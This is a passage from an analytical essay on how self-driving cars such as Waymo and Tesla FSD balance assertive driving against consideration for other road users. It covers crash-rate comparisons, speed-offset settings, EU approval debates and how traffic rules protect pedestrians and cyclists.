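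Penalties can come from the law instead of the vehicle. Millard-Ball suggests that cities could keep traffic moving by fencing off pavements, removing crossings and fining jaywalkers. In the merge, a fine would work if drivers who refused to make room lost more from it, on average, than they would by making room. But the driver in the main lane normally has right of way, so refusing is not an offence. At crossings, enforcement would restrict everyone on foot to save time for people in cars. Millard-Ball's other option accepts that cars will give way to pedestrians. Cities would create more pedestrian streets and have cars drop people off at the edge of busy districts.

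Reciprocity is a gentler approach. Suppose the gap is wide, so a driver loses only 1 by letting the machine in, and would gain 4 from being let in by a car from the same fleet on another day. The driver gains by making room if this raises the chance of a returned favour by more than 25 percentage points. No collision is necessary, because a driver who refuses only misses a later favour. However, the fleet would have to recognise individual drivers and record what they did, which amounts to tracking them. It would also have to make room less often for those who had refused, because drivers have no reason to return the favour if its cars let everyone in.

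People may not respond to a machine's favours as they do to a person's. Karpus and colleagues cite earlier work on repeated games in which algorithms learned to get people to cooperate, but the cooperation collapsed once people knew they were playing against a machine. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, summarise research suggesting that people find it acceptable to exploit machines, though the machine's appearance and signs of an emerging social norm can change how they behave. However, in the language-model experiments described earlier, fair agents got as much cooperation as humans did, while altruistic agents got less. A machine that sometimes requires something in return may therefore get more cooperation than one that always gives way.

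## Robots in public: driving style, safety record and rules

Driverless taxis have already had the problem of giving way too often. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs them in several American cities. For years its cars were the politest drivers in San Francisco, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). If a Waymo and another car reached a stop sign together, the Waymo waited. One regular passenger avoided them for trips downtown because they weren't agile enough. Her Waymo once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

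### "Confidently assertive" cars

Waymo has since tried to make its cars "confidently assertive", as Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told Bindley. He said Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive.

People noticed the difference in how Waymos drove. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. In San Francisco, a Waymo at a four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A pedestrian said a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. Another resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without fully stopping, but Waymo says it designs its cars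 to stop fully.

These few anecdotes don't show how often such things happen. Some may simply be mistakes. For example, a car that makes an illegal U-turn may have missed the sign.

Assertive driving isn't necessarily selfish. Ludwick's example is a delivery truck blocking the lane on a road with a double yellow line. Drivers aren't supposed to cross the line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. A human driver would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

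Suppose four cars are stuck behind the Waymo and, as in the merge, each car that waits loses 5. If the Waymo waits, the five cars lose a total of 25. If it goes around and the others follow through the same gap, each loses 1 and an oncoming driver who has to brake loses 6, for a total of 11. A planner that counts everyone's losses equally would therefore cross the line, and so would a selfish one. With nobody behind the Waymo, the losses are the same as in the merge, so the selfish planner would still cross but the considerate one would wait.

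Taking another driver's turn at a four-way stop is harder to defend, because it saves time for the car and anyone behind it by making the other driver wait. If Waymo's cars do this regularly, the company's concern about disrupting traffic explains only part of their new driving style.

### The crash record

Waymo reports that its cars have been in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have been over the same distance, about 180 instead of 1,020. The figures cover the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% lower, at about 3 instead of 58. Chance could easily have affected a count that small, but even a cautious estimate puts the reduction at about 85%. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't yet driven far enough.

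The improvement varies by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways, as in a lane change | 68 | 12 | 82% |
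| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of the injury crashes expected with human drivers. They matter for the merge because a car that cuts in risks being hit from behind. But they also include crashes in which a driver runs into a Waymo that has stopped normally, which Waymo's software can do little to prevent. The figures count every crash regardless of fault, so they don't separate the two kinds.

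### How the comparison works

To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed, Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the distance driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use and leaves out freeways.

It then counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo knows how often each of its own cars crashes, so it needs the second figure for human drivers. Comparing its cars with the first figure would make Waymo look worse than it is.

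Waymo then corrects for crashes that nobody reports to the police. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo assumes that 147 happened for every 100 in the police records.

Finally, Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their average is 3. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving there, the fair comparison is with a human rate of 5.

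Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they affect the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, which is reassuring because that comparison includes no such correction.

San Francisco also has a large influence on the overall reduction. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles, but the estimated human rates are 1.95 and 6.71. San Francisco accounts for about 59% of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided, but only 30% of the distance driven. The reduction in the other four areas together is still large, at about 73%.

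The comparison covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The reduction would be smaller against sober, attentive drivers, but there are no good figures for how far such drivers travel. Waymo's cars are also newer than average. In a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, so newer vehicles probably explain little of the difference.

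An independent study covering less driving also found a large reduction in crashes. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) summarises the study, which was done by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, but in Austin it had more than they did. Waymo's own figure of 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin doesn't contradict this, because it uses a different measure and runs to June 2026.

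The institute's data ends before the driving that Bindley describes, so it can't show whether assertive cars crash more. Waymo's data runs later but combines every version of its software. In December 2025, the company put its total distance at 100 million miles and reported 91% fewer serious crashes. Quartz (2026) reports a 94% reduction over 220 million miles up to March 2026, and by June the reduction was 95%. These totals overlap, and Waymo has updated its methods and added cities. Still, the cars probably drove most of that distance after their style changed, and there is no sign that serious crashes have become more common.

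### What crash counts leave out

In the comparison with human drivers, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, because police records also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. If a Waymo cut in and the driver behind swerved into another car, the comparison would omit the crash. The same rule applies to human drivers, so it isn't unfair to them, but it hides some of the harm that aggressive manoeuvres can cause.

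Most inconvenience to other people never leads to a crash. If Waymo's cars made another driver brake hard once every 100 miles, that would have happened 2.7 million times by June 2026 without changing the injury figures. The injury figures also leave out the time people lose behind a car that won't move, and the fright of a pedestrian when a car accelerates just after they have passed.

So the crash record is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, but it says little about whether they are considerate.

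Crash counts are popular partly because police have collected them for human drivers for decades, while nobody keeps a record of hard braking. Recordings from automated cars could fill some of this gap. Alhuraish and colleagues used Waymo's recordings to measure how much a car slows down after a human driver cuts in ahead of it. Researchers could also measure how much human drivers slow down after a Waymo cuts in ahead of them, and compare that with how much they slow down after another person does. Fright is harder to observe, so researchers would have to ask people about it.

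### When the driver chooses the speed

Waymo sets the driving style of its whole fleet, but Tesla lets each driver choose part of their car's style. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can do most of the driving while a person watches, ready to take over. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first regulator in the European Union to approve it. RDW said it had examined and tested the system for more than a year and a half, and stressed that a car with FSD isn't self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

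One setting, Speed Offset, let drivers set how far above the speed limit the car could go, up to 50%. In a 30 km/h zone, that allows 45 km/h, which makes the braking distance about 2.25 times as long. The driver arrives sooner, while people on the street bear much of the extra risk. The setting is a real example of letting owners decide how much weight their cars give to others.

In *Article 39*, a page about its request for exemptions from European rules, Tesla asks to let FSD drive at a speed appropriate to surrounding traffic, even when this is above the speed limit it has detected. The case for this is similar to Waymo's argument for assertiveness, because a car that is much slower than everyone else can make other drivers brake or overtake. But if every car matched the speed of the others, none would bring the traffic back down to the limit.

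The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, called in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) for the European Commission and EU countries to reject two of the system's speed functions. In November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut in the maximum speed offset from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). Drivers can now choose at most 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

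IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the speed offset now returns to zero each time the car starts and that other speed functions are off by default. The reset may matter as much as the lower maximum, since a driver who wants to speed now has to choose to on every trip instead of once. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Germany had said it would support approval across the EU if Tesla made the new name and the 10% limit part of the system.

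Ten EU countries had approved the system by early November, and others followed. As of early December, the EU as a whole has not approved it. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), member states may vote on 15 December.

### Courteous to cyclists, but too fast

A lower offset doesn't prevent speeding if the car has the wrong speed limit. The Belgian group Johanna.be, which campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD over three days and about 400 kilometres in July 2026. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that FSD exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h. The car recognised the 30 km/h signs but then often displayed a limit of 50 km/h.

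In November, Landymore (2026) gave more details of the same tests in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*. The car sped in 55% of the 30 km/h zones and showed the wrong limit in 90% of them. If the car uses a limit of 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, an offset of 10% allows it to drive at 55 km/h, and even an offset of zero allows 50 km/h.

The group also tested six cycle streets, where bicycles have priority and cars may not overtake them. The car didn't show the correct speed limit on any of them. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, and the person at the wheel had to stop it several times.

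Landymore's headline is misleading, because the group also found the car cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way when it didn't have to. The test was small and came from a campaigning organisation, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the car's failure on all six cycle streets suggests that the system lacked the rule, or at least didn't apply it.

Traffic rules can protect people whom a considerate objective would miss. A courtesy term in a planner's objective covers only people the planner has detected or predicted, so a car can be considerate to a cyclist in front of it and still drive too fast for the street. A 30 km/h limit also protects a child the planner has not detected or predicted, who is about to run out from behind a parked van.

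Tesla did not comment to Reuters on the Belgian tests. In a study published earlier that month, it had said that its cars don't speed excessively and match the traffic around them. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system in Belgium, said that the driver remains "100% responsible". That responsibility is difficult for drivers when the screen keeps showing them a limit of 50. They can still read the road signs, but the system makes it easier to stop looking for them.

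### Duties of safety and of consideration

Traffic law covers some considerate behaviour as well as safety, and the two can conflict. The right-hand column of this table gives examples from the cases above.

| Duty | What it mainly protects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Don't cross a double yellow line | The safety of oncoming drivers | A Waymo crosses it to pass a delivery truck |
| Don't obstruct traffic | Other people's time | A Waymo that stayed behind the truck would hold up everyone behind it |
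| Take turns at a four-way stop | Safety, and a fair order | A Waymo sets off with the car beside it |
| Keep to 30 km/h | Safety, and the comfort of people on the street | A Tesla averages 44 km/h |
| Don't overtake on a Belgian cycle street | The safety, comfort and priority of cyclists | A Tesla tries to pass |
| Report crashes to the US regulator | Safety | A pedestrian's fright leads to no report |

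The cycle street shows that a legislator can turn consideration for others into a rule that a machine can follow. The car only has to recognise the street and stay behind the cyclist, without estimating how much the cyclist dislikes a close pass or deciding how much weight to give that discomfort. Such rules are less useful where the right behaviour depends on the situation, as it does with the delivery truck.

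Enforcing traffic rules also requires someone to penalise. When San Bruno police stopped the Waymo after its illegal U-turn, there was no driver to fine. A Waymo operator apologised over a loudspeaker and said the company would look into it. Bindley reported in December 2025 that California police couldn't cite a car without a driver, but that the law was about to change. Penalising the company could have more effect than fining one driver, because a software change can correct the same fault in every car.

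With a supervised system, the police can cite the driver and regulators can investigate the manufacturer. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas in October 2025. The agency knew of 58 incidents, including some in which cars using FSD ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. A car that obeyed the law but regularly made other people brake would be much less likely to attract an investigation than one that committed such serious safety violations.

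European approval of driver assistance raises a similar question about whose interests the rules protect. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (April 2026) argued that Tesla's FSD appeared to go beyond even the forthcoming changes to UN Regulation 171, which covers such systems. It raised concerns about road safety, particularly hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. A car that starts its own lane changes also decides which drivers have to brake, and the SWOV report noted that regulators don't yet test how considerately it does so.
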